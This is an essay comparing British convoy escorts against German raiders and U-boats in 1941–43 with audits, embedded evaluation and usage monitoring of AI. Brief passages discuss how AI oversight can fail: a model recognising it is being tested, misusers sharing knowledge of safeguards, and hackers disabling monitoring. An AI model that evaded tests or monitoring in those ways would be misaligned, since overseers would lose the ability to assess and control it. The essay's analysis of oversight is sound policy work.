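# Does visible oversight deter AI misuse? The comparison with battleship convoy escorts

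## Deterrence, and who watches AI developers

Deterrence means causing someone not to act by making them expect to fail or to lose more than they gain. The idea comes from the study of war and crime, but it is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because criminals and governments can use the models companies build for cyberattacks and other harms. In February and March 1941, two German battleships hunting convoys in the Atlantic broke off their attacks each time they identified a British battleship in the escort. Strong, visible oversight of AI might deter misuse in the same way.

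The ships that turned away were surface raiders, warships or armed merchant ships with orders to sink merchant shipping. German submarines (U-boats) attacked the same convoys despite the battleships. Whether the escort deterred an attacker therefore depended on the kind of attacker, and the same is likely to hold for AI. *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin, Solow and Lum, 2015) describes a similar split on land. After the German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force during the Second World War, robbery rose sharply, because controlling it depends on police whom people can see, but fraud changed less.

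### Denial, punishment and displacement

Deterrence by denial makes an act look likely to fail, as when a thief walks past a bicycle because the lock looks too thick to cut. Deterrence by punishment makes an act that may well succeed not worth doing because of the likely penalty, as when a passenger who could easily ride without a ticket buys one because of the fine. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how states prevent invasions, reports that some classic theorists thought denial the more persuasive of the two. A would-be attacker can see a defence, but has to guess whether the defender intends to carry out a threatened punishment, and the defender may hesitate for fear of a wider conflict. Most real strategies mix denial and punishment. A battleship escorting a convoy did both, because it could keep a raider away from the merchant ships and cripple it far from any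 dockyard.

Immediate deterrence stops an act that is under way or about to begin, as when a speeding motorist brakes at the sight of a patrol car. General deterrence keeps people from trying in the first place because of what they believe about enforcement, as when a motorist never speeds on a road because he heard years ago that police watch it. The RAND study describes general deterrence as easier, because most of the people it works on had no pressing reason to act on any given day. Immediate deterrence has to stop someone with urgent motives who has often begun preparations, which make it harder to back down. The encounters of 1941 were cases of immediate deterrence. Much of what people want from AI oversight is general deterrence, since no auditor is present when a company decides, months before a release, how much to spend on safeguards.

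Deterred offenders can move to another target, place, time or method, which is called displacement. For example, a burglar may skip a house with an alarm and break in next door. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, also counts a switch to a different kind of offence. It uses the term only for offenders who continue offending, so a newcomer who takes over an imprisoned drug dealer's corner is a replacement. Displacement does not necessarily cancel the gain. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one district and 50 extra crimes occur in the next, there are still 50 fewer crimes overall. But offenders may also move to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims, and then the measure has done harm.

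Sometimes crime instead falls in places the measure never covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where evaluators had looked for it and diffusion in 27 percent. These figures suggest that displacement is not inevitable, but they come from evaluations of projects that make particular crimes harder to commit in particular settings. A well-funded group that can pay people to search for another way in will probably find one more often than the offenders in those evaluations did.

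### Deterring, detecting, preventing

A locked display case prevents theft regardless of what the thief expects. A camera above the case detects theft but may not stop it. Deterrence depends only on the thief's expectations, so even a dummy camera can sometimes deter theft.

Nagin and colleagues draw a related line between two jobs of the police. As sentinels, officers discourage a crime by their presence. As apprehension agents, they catch someone afterwards, and by then deterrence has failed. In the paper's model an offender goes after a target only if

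G − (p × q × S) − C > K

Here G is the expected gain, p the probability of capture, q the probability of a penalty after capture, and S the cost of that penalty. C covers other costs, such as shame or a victim who fights back, and K is the smallest profit for which the offender will bother. Rearranging gives the highest risk of capture that the offender will accept:

p* = (G − C − K) / (q × S)

Suppose that p* is 40 percent. A target with a 30 percent risk of capture will attract crime repeatedly, and police will make an arrest in 30 percent of cases. If they raise the risk above 40 percent, both the crimes and the arrests stop. In one worked example, police do this for every target whose risk was between 30 and 40 percent. Crime falls by more than half, and the share of crimes that end in arrest drops from 30 percent to 22.5 percent, because the targets that still attract crime are the ones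 where capture is least likely.

The model is a way to think about deterrence rather than measure it, and its inventors doubt that anyone could estimate its parameters. Still, it shows how the number of accounts an AI company closes for misuse can mislead people judging its oversight. That number counts detections, which could rise because the company is looking harder or because more people are attempting misuse, and could fall because deterrence has begun to work.

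### Kinds of AI oversight

The most ambitious proposals concern third-party audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits in which independent experts, with deep access to information the company does not publish, verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out that it has deceived them about something important only at the highest level. When the paper appeared in January 2026, the best existing audits reached only the lowest level, and the top two were not yet feasible. This is a problem for deterrence, because a developer with something to hide could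 correctly work out that its auditors could not rule out a determined deception.

In government inspection, public officials take the auditors' place, sometimes with legal powers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for fines. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, those tests revealed safety problems that the developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders find problems that insiders miss, but it doesn't show whether any developer behaved better beforehand because it expected the tests.

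Testing shortly before release can also miss risks that a third kind of oversight, embedded evaluation, is meant to catch. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for using them. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, is working to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has a stake in the argument, but the first two reasons don't depend on who gives them.

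In September 2026 leading AI companies committed to letting such evaluators in. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if decision-makers ignore their findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) expresses the same concern in its title. An evaluator who works on site but has no influence does little to deter a developer who is considering a shortcut.

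Governments can also require companies to report on themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and notify the state of serious incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way the state implements it to matter well beyond California. Such reports deter little unless somebody can check them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list possible checks, including protected channels for whistleblowers and auditors based permanently inside the company, like compliance monitors in finance. They see no technical obstacle to required reporting, outside evaluation or whistleblower channels. Placing auditors inside companies would take significant work, and AI systems that audit developers automatically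 do not exist even as working prototypes.

All these arrangements are ways of watching the company, but in usage monitoring the company watches its customers. Software scans customers' requests and the model's responses, and flags signs of misuse, such as an attempt to write malicious code. Staff may then review the account. The company can refuse the request, close the account or tell the police.

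### Developers, customers and states

These forms of oversight might deter the developer, a customer who misuses its model, or a state acting as developer or customer.

The convoy comparison fits developers worst. An escort protected merchant ships from outside attackers, and the merchant captains had no reason to hide from the warships. An audit examines the developer itself, which is in the merchant ship's position but has mixed motives, because it wants to be safe and also wants to release its product before a competitor does. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a model early. They also note that developers can do much to influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns of it.

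On the other hand, a developer is easy to find and has a lot to lose. It has offices, investors and customers who may leave. The same paper suggests that a company expecting independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. That would be general deterrence of carelessness, though the suggestion is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

A customer intent on misuse looks more like the raider, an outsider with a target who meets a defender on the way. Usage monitoring takes the place of the escort. A lookout could identify a battleship from miles away, but a customer has to infer how strong the monitoring is from refused requests, closed accounts and whatever the company publishes. Companies have reason to publish less, because details about safeguards help people break them. Monitoring also covers the tool rather than the victim, so someone can avoid it by getting the same help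 from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run where its maker can't monitor it.

Audits of AI developers can deter a customer who might misuse an AI system, but only indirectly. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei runs Anthropic, so his claim places responsibility on companies like his own. An audit that leads a developer to fix a weak safeguard prevents some misuse by making attempts fail, and it deters misuse once would-be misusers hear of the failures and stop trying.

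A state that builds models itself is a developer, and it can usually keep inspectors out. A state can also be a customer, if a state-backed group (hackers or propagandists who work for a government or with its support) opens accounts with a commercial service. Its agents may work where no foreign police can reach them. Both situations can weaken punishment as a deterrent. In the formula from criminology, if the expected penalty, q × S, is smaller than the net gain, G − C − K, then p* rises above 100 percent and even certain detection will not deter. A very rich company could be in the same position if the largest possible fine is small compared with what a model earns. Denial would still have some force, because a state or a company also loses something when an operation fails.

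States also weigh acting against not acting, and sometimes they fear inaction more. *What Deters and Why* gives the example of Soviet leaders in 1979, who played down the risks of invading Afghanistan because they feared losing a client state. A government convinced that a rival is about to pull ahead in AI might similarly discount the risk of detection. *What Deters and Why* also warns that measures meant to deter can provoke the other side, which interprets them in its own way. It deals only with states, while Nagin and colleagues have burglars and robbers in mind. Neither work covers a large company with lawyers and a lead to protect, so any lesson for AI developers has to be argued from both.

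### Four conditions

Both literatures locate deterrence in the mind of the person or government to be deterred. NSI (2024), a research firm writing on how people perceive the risk of punishment, holds that deterrence requires surveillance that raises the perceived likelihood of capture. Applied to AI, this yields four conditions, which the naval record and the later evidence can test. Visible oversight should deter an actor if:

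1. The actor sees the oversight. Secret monitoring may catch people, but it cannot discourage anyone who has no idea that it exists.
2. The actor believes that the oversight can detect or stop the act. A bluff may meet this condition for a time, and strong oversight that looks weak will not.
3. The actor fears the consequence, whether that is a fine, exposure, the loss of an account or months of wasted work.
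4. The actor has no easier route to the same end, such as an unescorted merchant ship or a model that nobody monitors.

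## What battleship escorts did to German surface raiders

Admiral Günther Lütjens left Kiel in January 1941 with the battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, under orders to sink merchant ships carrying supplies to Britain. The German navy called the raid Operation Berlin. After two months, Lütjens brought both ships safely into the French port of Brest. Roskill (1954) concluded in the British official history, *The War at Sea*, that battleship escorts had certainly saved two convoys from disaster during the raid. But Lütjens sank or captured 22 merchant ships, all sailing without an escort.

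The British had only recently begun to use battleships in this way. After a German cruiser attacked a troop convoy on Christmas Day 1940, the Royal Navy sent battleships with as many Britain-bound convoys as it could. Westbound convoys had no such protection, and their ships split up in mid-ocean and went on alone.

### What the orders allowed

Lütjens's main targets were the HX convoys, which sailed regularly from Halifax in Canada. The planners hoped that two battleships together could overwhelm a convoy's escort and then sink many merchant ships. But they forbade him to attack a convoy with an escort as strong as his own force, and they counted a British battleship as that strong. Most British battleships had 15-inch guns, while the German ships had 11-inch guns but were much faster.

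German raiders had reason to avoid a British battleship even if it could not sink them. They might have won the fight, but a single shell in an engine room could slow a raider enough for pursuing British ships to catch it, and the planners reasoned that serious damage to either German ship would end the raid. Germany also had few large warships, and the navy's pre-war plans already called for raiders to attack merchant ships and avoid combat.

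Lütjens was sometimes more cautious than his orders required. On 28 January, as he tried to enter the Atlantic south of Iceland, his ships' radar picked up two British cruisers, and the crew of one, HMS Naiad, briefly sighted him. He was under orders to hold his course if the British saw him during the breakout, but he turned away, refuelled in the Arctic and slipped through north of Iceland a week later. Roskill thinks this saved him from meeting the main British fleet, which was waiting nearby.

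### HX 106 and HMS Ramillies

Lütjens knew the British had two battleships in Canada for escort work, but he believed they turned back after the first part of the crossing, so he searched east of where he thought they left their convoys. At dawn on 8 February he found HX 106, a convoy of 41 ships, and separated his battleships to attack it from two sides. At 9:47 lookouts on Scharnhorst saw the top of a mast belonging to HMS Ramillies, an old British battleship, and Lütjens called off the attack.

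Before the order to withdraw arrived, Captain Kurt-Caesar Hoffmann took Scharnhorst to within 12 miles of the convoy. He wanted Ramillies to chase him, which would have left the merchant ships exposed to Gneisenau. His ship was about 11 knots faster than Ramillies, so he probably thought the risk was small. That evening Lütjens reprimanded him by radio for breaking the rule against engaging equal forces.

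Hoffmann and Lütjens had faced the same British battleship, Ramillies, and drawn different conclusions. Hoffmann thought he could lure her away from the convoy, and only his admiral's orders stopped him from trying. The trick might have failed. Roskill heads his chapter with Royal Navy instructions from 1806 that tell an officer in charge of a convoy never to chase, and a captain who followed them would have stayed with the merchant ships. Still, if Hoffmann had been in command, or if the orders had been looser, the sight of Ramillies alone would probably not have deterred an attack.

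The British didn't know what they had prevented. The crew of Ramillies saw only one ship, at long range, and took it for a cruiser. An AI company whose monitoring discourages a criminal will usually know even less, because someone who never opens an account leaves no trace.

On 9 February German headquarters told Lütjens that the British had seen him. He expected them to strengthen the escort of every convoy in the area, so he stayed near Greenland until 17 February. A storm during those days disabled many of Scharnhorst's gun turrets, and repairs took three days, so Ramillies was not the cause of the whole pause.

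### SL 67 and HMS Malaya

Lütjens next moved west, where he expected weaker protection. He let two lone merchant ships pass on 17 and 18 February, because a radio alarm from either might have caused the British to reroute the convoys he was looking for. On 22 February, about 500 miles east of Newfoundland, he found ships from a westbound convoy that had just dispersed and sank five, totalling 25,784 tons. One of the ships sent a warning, so he left for the route between Sierra Leone and Britain.

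There he found convoy SL 67, whose escort included HMS Malaya, another old battleship. *8th March 1941*, a short online account of the episode, puts the convoy at 54 ships. Malaya's seaplane spotted the German ships on 7 March, and the Germans sighted the convoy later that day. Lütjens identified Malaya and held off. He looked for the convoy again the next day, and Gneisenau found it at 1:30 p.m. Four hours later he moved in to attack, recognised Malaya and broke off at high speed.

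Roskill describes a single encounter, on 8 March, but the war diary of *U-105* (Schewe, 1941) records signals showing that the German battleships had reported the convoy by the afternoon of 7 March. Lütjens therefore gave up the same target on two consecutive days because of *Malaya*. After that, he had another reason to leave the area, because he knew the British had reported his position. *Malaya* could not have caught him, but her seaplane could report his position to faster ships.

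### HMS Rodney and the 22 ships

On 9 March Lütjens sank one more ship sailing alone. He then returned to the Halifax route with two supply ships, which he used as extra lookouts so his force could search a front 120 miles wide. On 15 and 16 March he sank or captured 16 merchant ships, totalling 81,912 tons. Most had recently been in westbound convoys.

The battleship HMS Rodney was nearby, escorting convoy HX 114. After one of the attacked ships sent a distress call, Rodney handed the convoy to another battleship and steamed towards the position. That evening her crew sighted Gneisenau, which was picking up survivors from a ship she had sunk. Gneisenau escaped, and Rodney's crew learned the ship's identity only from survivors in the water.

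Rodney's arrival was more a failed attempt to catch Lütjens than a case of deterrence. The attack had already happened, and he was about to leave anyway because he had orders to be out of the North Atlantic by 17 March. His withdrawal from Rodney fits the pattern of avoiding battleships, but nobody can say that it saved a merchant ship.

The 22 ships totaled 115,622 tons. Lütjens was looking for Britain-bound convoys and found two, but he had his greatest success against ships sailing the other way. Criminologists would call this displacement to another target and another place. The British could not prevent it because they did not have enough battleships to escort traffic in both directions.

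### The submarines that got past Malaya

SL 67 is also an example of displacement to another method. When Lütjens decided not to attack on 7 March, he used his battleships as scouts for German submarines. Through the evening, submarine headquarters relayed the convoy's position, course and speed to the boats in the area. According to Schewe, who commanded U-105, headquarters also told them to aim at battleships first if they had a good chance and were certain the ships were British. The Germans wanted the submarines to sink Malaya so that Scharnhorst and Gneisenau could attack the merchant ships.

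The warning about identification was sensible. Schulz (1941) recorded in the war diary *U-124* that on the night of 5 March he had reported two unknown heavy ships before recognising them against the moon as Scharnhorst and Gneisenau.

Schulz found SL 67 in the early hours of 8 March. The night was too bright for a surface attack, so he got ahead of the convoy, waited for the moon to set, and let the ships come to him. He fired six torpedoes in 21 minutes, most of them from between 700 and 2,000 metres, before a destroyer forced him to dive. He believed he had sunk five ships, although the list of victims that accompanies his diary shows four. Schewe sank a fifth, the Harmodius. The convoy lost 28,488 tons of shipping in all, hours after Malaya had protected it from two battleships.

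Schulz's account of the attack mentions the destroyer and a searchlight but not Malaya. Her 15-inch guns could do little against a small boat that her crew couldn't see, so he had no reason to fear them. To a surface raider Malaya was a strong and visible defence, which met the first two conditions for deterrence, but to a submarine commander at night she was a large target. A submarine also sank two tankers from HX 106. They were among several ships that had fallen behind on 10 February, the day Ramillies left the convoy.

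None of the torpedoes on 8 March hit Malaya, so Lütjens found her still on guard that afternoon. Her next convoy was SL 68. In the war diary *U-106*, Oesten (1941) describes seeing her on 16 March between the columns of merchant ships, often changing speed. Shortly afterwards he sank a lone steamer nearby, and he guessed that the convoy's destroyers stayed away because they were protecting Malaya. On the night of 20 March he torpedoed Malaya, which reached Trinidad and then spent four months in dock in New York. Between 17 and 21 March his boat and U-105 also sank seven merchant ships from the convoy.

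The torpedo could have left a convoy open to the German battleships, but Lütjens was already on his way to Brest. If an escort deters only one kind of attacker, another kind can remove it and let the first one in. The same could happen with AI oversight if, for example, hackers disabled a company's monitoring and ordinary criminals then misused its AI.

### Weaker escorts

The table compares the two battleship cases with other wartime raids in which the escorts were different. It counts only merchant ships that surface raiders sank.

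| Convoy | Raider | Escort | Ships sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| HX 84, November 1940 | Admiral Scheer | One armed merchant cruiser | 5 of 37 |
| WS 5A, December 1940 | Admiral Hipper | Three cruisers and an aircraft carrier | 0 of 20 |
| HX 106, February 1941 | Scharnhorst and Gneisenau | One battleship | 0 of 41 |
| SLS 64, February 1941 | Admiral Hipper | None | 7 of 19 |
| SL 67, March 1941 | Scharnhorst and Gneisenau | One battleship, with smaller ships | 0 of 54 |
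| JW 51B, December 1942 | Admiral Hipper and Lützow | Destroyers, later two cruisers | 0 of 14 |
| JW 55B, December 1943 | Scharnhorst | Destroyers, cruisers and a distant battleship | 0 of 19 |

Convoy HX 84's only escort was HMS Jervis Bay, an armed merchant cruiser (a passenger liner fitted with guns). She did not deter Admiral Scheer, a powerful raider known as a pocket battleship, but she did help defend the convoy. Her captain, Edward Fegen, attacked Scheer, and the merchant ships scattered behind smoke while he fought. The Germans sank Jervis Bay, but Roskill credits Fegen with saving all but five of the merchant ships.

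The Germans soon learned how weak armed merchant cruisers were. In 1940 the disguised raider Thor fought two of them and seriously damaged both. According to Roskill, word that these ships were little threat quickly reached the other raiders, and their crews grew more confident. Thor sank a third cruiser in April 1941. Visible protection can therefore lose its effect once somebody tests it and tells others the result. People who misuse AI models can also share what they learn about safeguards, and they can do it faster than crews at sea could.

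The cruisers with WS 5A protected it by fighting. The heavy cruiser Admiral Hipper followed the convoy through the night of Christmas Eve and attacked at dawn. Her captain had not discovered how strong the escort was, and the cruisers surprised him and drove her off with slight damage. On her next voyage she was allowed to attack lightly escorted convoys, and on 12 February she met SLS 64, whose 19 ships had no escort. She sank seven of them, totalling 32,806 tons.

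Destroyers achieved something closer to deterrence in the Barents Sea, north of Norway, on 31 December 1942. Admiral Hipper, the pocket battleship Lützow and six German destroyers attacked convoy JW 51B. The British destroyers were far weaker, but they carried torpedoes that could cripple a large ship. They repeatedly turned towards Hipper as if to fire but held back their torpedoes, because the threat would end once they had used them. Vice Admiral Oskar Kummetz, who led the German force, had received a signal urging caution even against an equal enemy. He kept his distance until two British cruisers arrived, and then withdrew. The British lost a destroyer and a minesweeper, and the Germans lost a destroyer, but every merchant ship survived.

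The Battle of the Barents Sea suggests that an escort does not need to match a raider's firepower if it can do more damage than the raider's commanders are willing to accept. Hitler, furious that the cautious attack had failed, ordered the navy to scrap its large ships. Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the navy's commander, resigned, and his successor, Karl Dönitz, persuaded Hitler to keep some of them.

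### The battleship nobody saw

By December 1943 the German navy had reason to prove that its surface raiders were still useful. Scharnhorst left Norway on Christmas Day to attack JW 55B, a convoy on its way to the Soviet Union. Rear Admiral Erich Bey, who was in command, had orders to break off if he met heavy ships. British cruisers drove him away from the convoy twice the next day, and one of their shells destroyed his forward radar. He then turned for home.

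Bey did not know that the battleship HMS Duke of York was approaching from the south-west. The battleship's first salvo, late that afternoon, surprised his crew. Its gunfire slowed Scharnhorst. Cruisers and destroyers attacked Scharnhorst with torpedoes, and she sank that evening off the North Cape, the northern tip of Norway. Only 36 of nearly 2,000 men survived.

If Bey had known about Duke of York in the morning, his orders would have sent him home, and the British would probably have lost their chance to sink Scharnhorst. In 1941 Ramillies and Malaya protected their convoys because Lütjens could see them, but he then sank other ships. In 1943 Duke of York was hidden and did not deter the raid, but it made sure that Scharnhorst never attacked another convoy. Until the cruisers stepped in, however, the merchant ships faced an attack that a visible battleship might have prevented.

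### What the raiders believed

A lookout's sighting can turn a ship away within minutes. Beliefs about escorts acted more slowly but had much wider effects. They determined where Lütjens searched, and they kept some raiders away from ships that the raiders never saw clearly or never found.

In January 1941 Admiral Scheer looked for WS 5A, the troop convoy that Hipper had attacked on Christmas Day. Roskill reports that her captain did not want to fight the powerful escort he believed it had. He never found the convoy, so nobody can say what he would have done. Later that month the disguised raider Atlantis sighted a large liner in the Indian Ocean. Her captain took it for the Queen Mary, assumed it was well armed and probably had a cruiser with it, and turned away. The Queen Mary was in Sydney at the time, and Roskill suggests the ship was the liner Strathaird.

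The captain of Atlantis misidentified a ship he had seen, and his mistake protected it. Lütjens made the opposite mistake before he met HX 106. He believed that the battleships turned back early, so their presence in Canada did not deter him, and he stayed away from the convoy only after sighting one. He later believed, correctly, that westbound ships had less protection, and this led him to nearly all of his victims.

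This limits what we can conclude from the sightings about general deterrence. Roskill notes that between April and December 1940 disguised raiders sank or captured only ships sailing alone, even though many convoys had very weak escorts. The escorts may have deterred them, but convoys were also hard to find, and disguised raiders relied on surprising one ship at a time, so they might have chosen lone ships anyway.

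### Convoys saved and shipping saved

German battleships sank none of the 95 merchant ships in HX 106 and SL 67, which were escorted by the battleships Ramillies and Malaya. Of two convoys attacked without a battleship escort, SLS 64 lost 37 percent of its ships to one cruiser, and HX 84 lost 14 percent while Jervis Bay fought. At those rates, HX 106 and SL 67 would have lost between 13 and 35 ships. The rates come from only two attacks, so this range is an illustration, not an estimate.

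The 22 ships that Lütjens sank or captured elsewhere also count. If he would have taken them anyway, the two escorts saved between 13 and 35 ships. If he took them only because he had to leave the convoys alone, the result is between 9 extra ships lost and 13 saved. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A raider that attacks a convoy uses ammunition and fuel, then has to leave before the hunters arrive. Hipper went straight back to port after SLS 64, whereas Lütjens still had plenty of ammunition when he met the dispersed ships in March.

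The raiders also did damage by delaying convoys. After Scheer attacked HX 84, the Admiralty recalled three convoys, and the normal schedule did not resume until 17 November, twelve days after the attack. Roskill judges that Britain lost more imports to the delay than to the sinkings. Operation Berlin also disrupted the convoys, and the escorts could not prevent this because the raiders' presence in the Atlantic caused it.

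Escorting convoys also left the Royal Navy with fewer ships for hunting. In late March, Scheer and Hipper returned to Germany through waters north and west of Iceland that the British were not watching closely enough. Many of the fleet's battleships and cruisers were with convoys or searching for Lütjens. A regulator with few skilled auditors would face a similar choice between stationing them inside a few AI companies and sending them to look for developers that nobody is watching.

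Stopping every surface raider would have solved only part of Britain's problem. In March 1941 Scharnhorst and Gneisenau accounted for all the merchant ships lost to German surface warships, 17 ships totalling 89,838 tons. Submarines sank 41 ships totalling 243,020 tons that month, and aircraft sank another 41. Roskill puts the month's losses from all causes at 139 ships and more than half a million tons.

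### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that battleships deterred raiders comes from two convoys. Lütjens turned away from them three times in all, within a month and under a single set of orders, so these are not independent tests and cannot show how often a battleship would deter raiders in general. They are more convincing than their number suggests because the reason he turned away is on record. The orders specified the kind of escort to avoid, Lütjens withdrew when he identified one, and he reprimanded the captain who wanted to do otherwise.

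The deterrent effect could easily have disappeared. After Operation Berlin, the German navy relaxed its rule against engaging battleship escorts. A battleship could now engage the escort while an accompanying cruiser attacked the merchant ships, which was similar to what Hoffmann had wanted to do in February. Malaya and Ramillies would have had the same guns as before, but the sight of them would have deterred raiders less. An AI developer's willingness to take risks also depends partly on policy, which its leaders can change when a competitor pulls ahead.

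The British never found out how well a battleship escort would work against the new tactics. Lütjens sailed again in May 1941 with the battleship Bismarck and the cruiser Prinz Eugen. He sank HMS Hood, a British battlecruiser, but British ships sank Bismarck on 27 May before she reached a convoy, and Lütjens died with her. Lütjens had left two convoys alone because of their escorts, but Hitler forbade further battleship raids into the Atlantic only after losing Bismarck.

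## What deterred U-boats: escorts and aircraft, seen and unseen

Battleships could not find a submerged U-boat and were targets themselves. HMS Malaya failed to protect convoy SL 67 from submarines. In October 1939, a U-boat slipped into Scapa Flow, the British fleet's anchorage in Scotland, and sank the battleship Royal Oak.

The ships that could hurt a U-boat were the much smaller destroyers and corvettes. They carried sonar, which locates a submerged boat by bouncing sound off it, and depth charges, which explode under water. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) describes how U-boat captains soon got around sonar by attacking on the surface at night, where it could not detect them and their boats were faster. Escorts then needed radar to find the U-boats, but until the spring of 1943 it often failed to detect a surfaced boat before the boat was close enough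 to fire.

Captains who could see such an escort still attacked. In October 1941, six U-boats waited off Gibraltar for convoy HG 75. For days before the convoy left, British warships hunted them and sank one. Syrett's *The Battle for Convoy HG-75, 22-29 October 1941* quotes orders from German headquarters telling the boats to move as far west as they needed to if hunted. They moved, came back and followed the convoy. By 26 October they had sunk three merchant ships, crippled a fourth and torpedoed the destroyer Cossack, which sank the next day.

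### Counting the ships saved

During the war, British and American scientists measured how much protection different escorts gave, work they called operational research. The physicist Patrick Blackett, one of the field's founders, advised Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that patrolled the sea, and then moved to the Admiralty. According to a book review from the Naval Submarine League, Blackett began with the records of past convoys, and another analyst supplied the theory afterwards.

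*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a US Navy report, similarly analyzed 148 attacks by groups of U-boats in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942. For each level of escort, it calculated the number of ships sunk per U-boat in the attacking group.

| Escorts | Average number of escorts | Attacks | Ships sunk per U-boat | Prediction of the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 3.4 | 22 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
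| 5–9 | 6.7 | 51 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 10–15 | 11.1 | 75 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

A simple formula fits these figures fairly well:

ships sunk per U-boat = 1.2 − 0.075 × number of escorts

The analysts assumed that a U-boat facing no escort would sink about 1.2 ships. Each extra escort lowers that number by raising the chance of finding the boat before it fires. Going from six escorts to nine would cut losses by 30 percent.

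The formula reaches zero at 16 escorts, which surprised the analysts. They had expected each additional escort to add less protection than the one before, since a few boats would always get through. They considered deterrence as one explanation, since U-boat captains may have been unwilling to press an attack on a convoy with 15 or more escorts. They could not test this because their figures covered only attacks that took place, which excluded any captain who saw a strong escort and left.

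The wartime studies also showed that large convoys were safer. Lloyd and colleagues explain that a convoy with four times as many ships covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter, so four times as many escorts would be twice as close together.

That reasoning assumes that a U-boat has to get past the escorts before it can attack. Royal Navy analysts worried that groups of U-boats might instead fire long-range torpedoes into the convoy from outside the escort screen. Lloyd and colleagues simulated this tactic and found that it would have sunk many more ships. The Germans never adopted it, partly because they had no operational research of their own and partly because they celebrated captains who slipped inside a convoy and sank ships one by one.

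The effect of aircraft is easier to measure, because the same convoys spent some days with air cover and others without it. Between August and December 1942, U-boats in contact with convoys torpedoed 75 ships on 43 days without air cover, or 1.75 a day. On 38 days with air cover they torpedoed 23, or 0.60 a day. The groups of U-boats were about the same size in both cases.

Blackett used such figures to estimate the value of one Liberator, a long-range American bomber. At the higher rate, about 66 ships would have been lost in the 38 days with air cover, so the aircraft saved about 43. They flew 147 sorties, and each aircraft lasted about 40 sorties on average, so each Liberator saved roughly 12 ships. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) follows Blackett's own arithmetic and gives about 13. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal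 Air Force* (1963) gives 16 because it adds the ships saved when aircraft sank U-boats.

Most of the benefit therefore came without sinking any U-boats. A U-boat of that period was too slow under water to keep up with most convoys, so an aircraft that made it dive could cause it to lose contact, even without attacking.

### Aircraft that could only be seen

Coastal Command began the war short of aircraft and airfields, as its commander, Frederick Bowhill, recalled in *Despatch by ACM Sir Frederick W Bowhill on the Air Operations*. He made up some of the shortage by bluffing, sending out Tiger Moths and other light training aircraft that were unarmed and could fly for two and a half hours at most. People called these flights the scarecrow patrol.

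G. G. Barrett, an RAF officer, told a London audience in January 1942 that U-boats had dived at the sight of these aircraft without waiting to find out whether they could attack. He believed that the patrols saved much shipping. *Scarecrow Patrol*, a newspaper report of the talk, gives no number of ships, and Barrett was praising his own service. But the captains' behaviour makes sense, because they could have lost the boat if they had stayed up to identify the aircraft, and diving only delayed them. Time's *One-Way Airline* tells much the same story and adds that the Germans eventually caught on.

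Armed aircraft were not much more dangerous at first. According to the Air Ministry, about 1 percent of air attacks on U-boats up to August 1941 definitely sank the boat, and another 2.5 percent probably did. Crews usually set their depth charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down, too deep to do much damage to a boat at the surface. So for two years, U-boat captains dived mainly because they believed aircraft were dangerous, even though air attacks rarely sank a boat. This fits the second of the four conditions for deterrence.

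The effect ended soon after the aircraft left. On the morning of 23 October 1941, one of the U-boats following convoy HG 75 reported that aircraft had kept it under water. Other boats stayed in contact with the convoy, and that night one of them torpedoed Cossack.

### Aircraft painted to be seen later

Coastal Command also wanted to sink U-boats. To do so, its aircraft had to get close before the U-boat dived, and they usually failed. In at least 60 percent of sightings up to May 1941, the U-boat was already diving or under water when the airmen first saw it, so its lookouts had probably seen the aircraft first.

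Many of the aircraft had come from night bombing and were black to avoid reflecting searchlights. By day, a black aircraft stands out against a pale sky. The light that the sea reflects onto the underside of an aircraft is only about one-twentieth as strong as the light from an overcast sky, so even a perfectly white aircraft would look dark from below, though less dark than a black one.

By the end of 1941 Coastal Command had adopted white paint for the undersides and sides of its aircraft for most work over the Atlantic. Smithsonian Magazine's *Paint It White* reports that in tests the paint cut the distance at which people could see an aircraft by a fifth, and Lancaster University reports about the same figure. Evan Williams, a physicist working for Coastal Command, calculated that this would lead to 30 percent more sightings and sinkings. His forecast is hard to check against later results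 because depth charges and radar were improving too. From July 1942, for example, aircraft had depth charges that could explode at 25 feet.

Painting aircraft white made them harder to see, which reduced their deterrent effect. If a U-boat's lookouts missed a distant aircraft, the boat stayed on the surface, and if the aircrew missed the boat too, it continued towards the convoy at full speed.

### Radar that the crews could hear

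Radar let aircraft find surfaced U-boats in the dark, and from mid-1942 a powerful searchlight, the Leigh Light, let aircraft attack them. The best place for this was the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross to and from their French bases. In autumn 1942 the Germans responded with a receiver that picked up the radar signal and warned the crew in time to dive.

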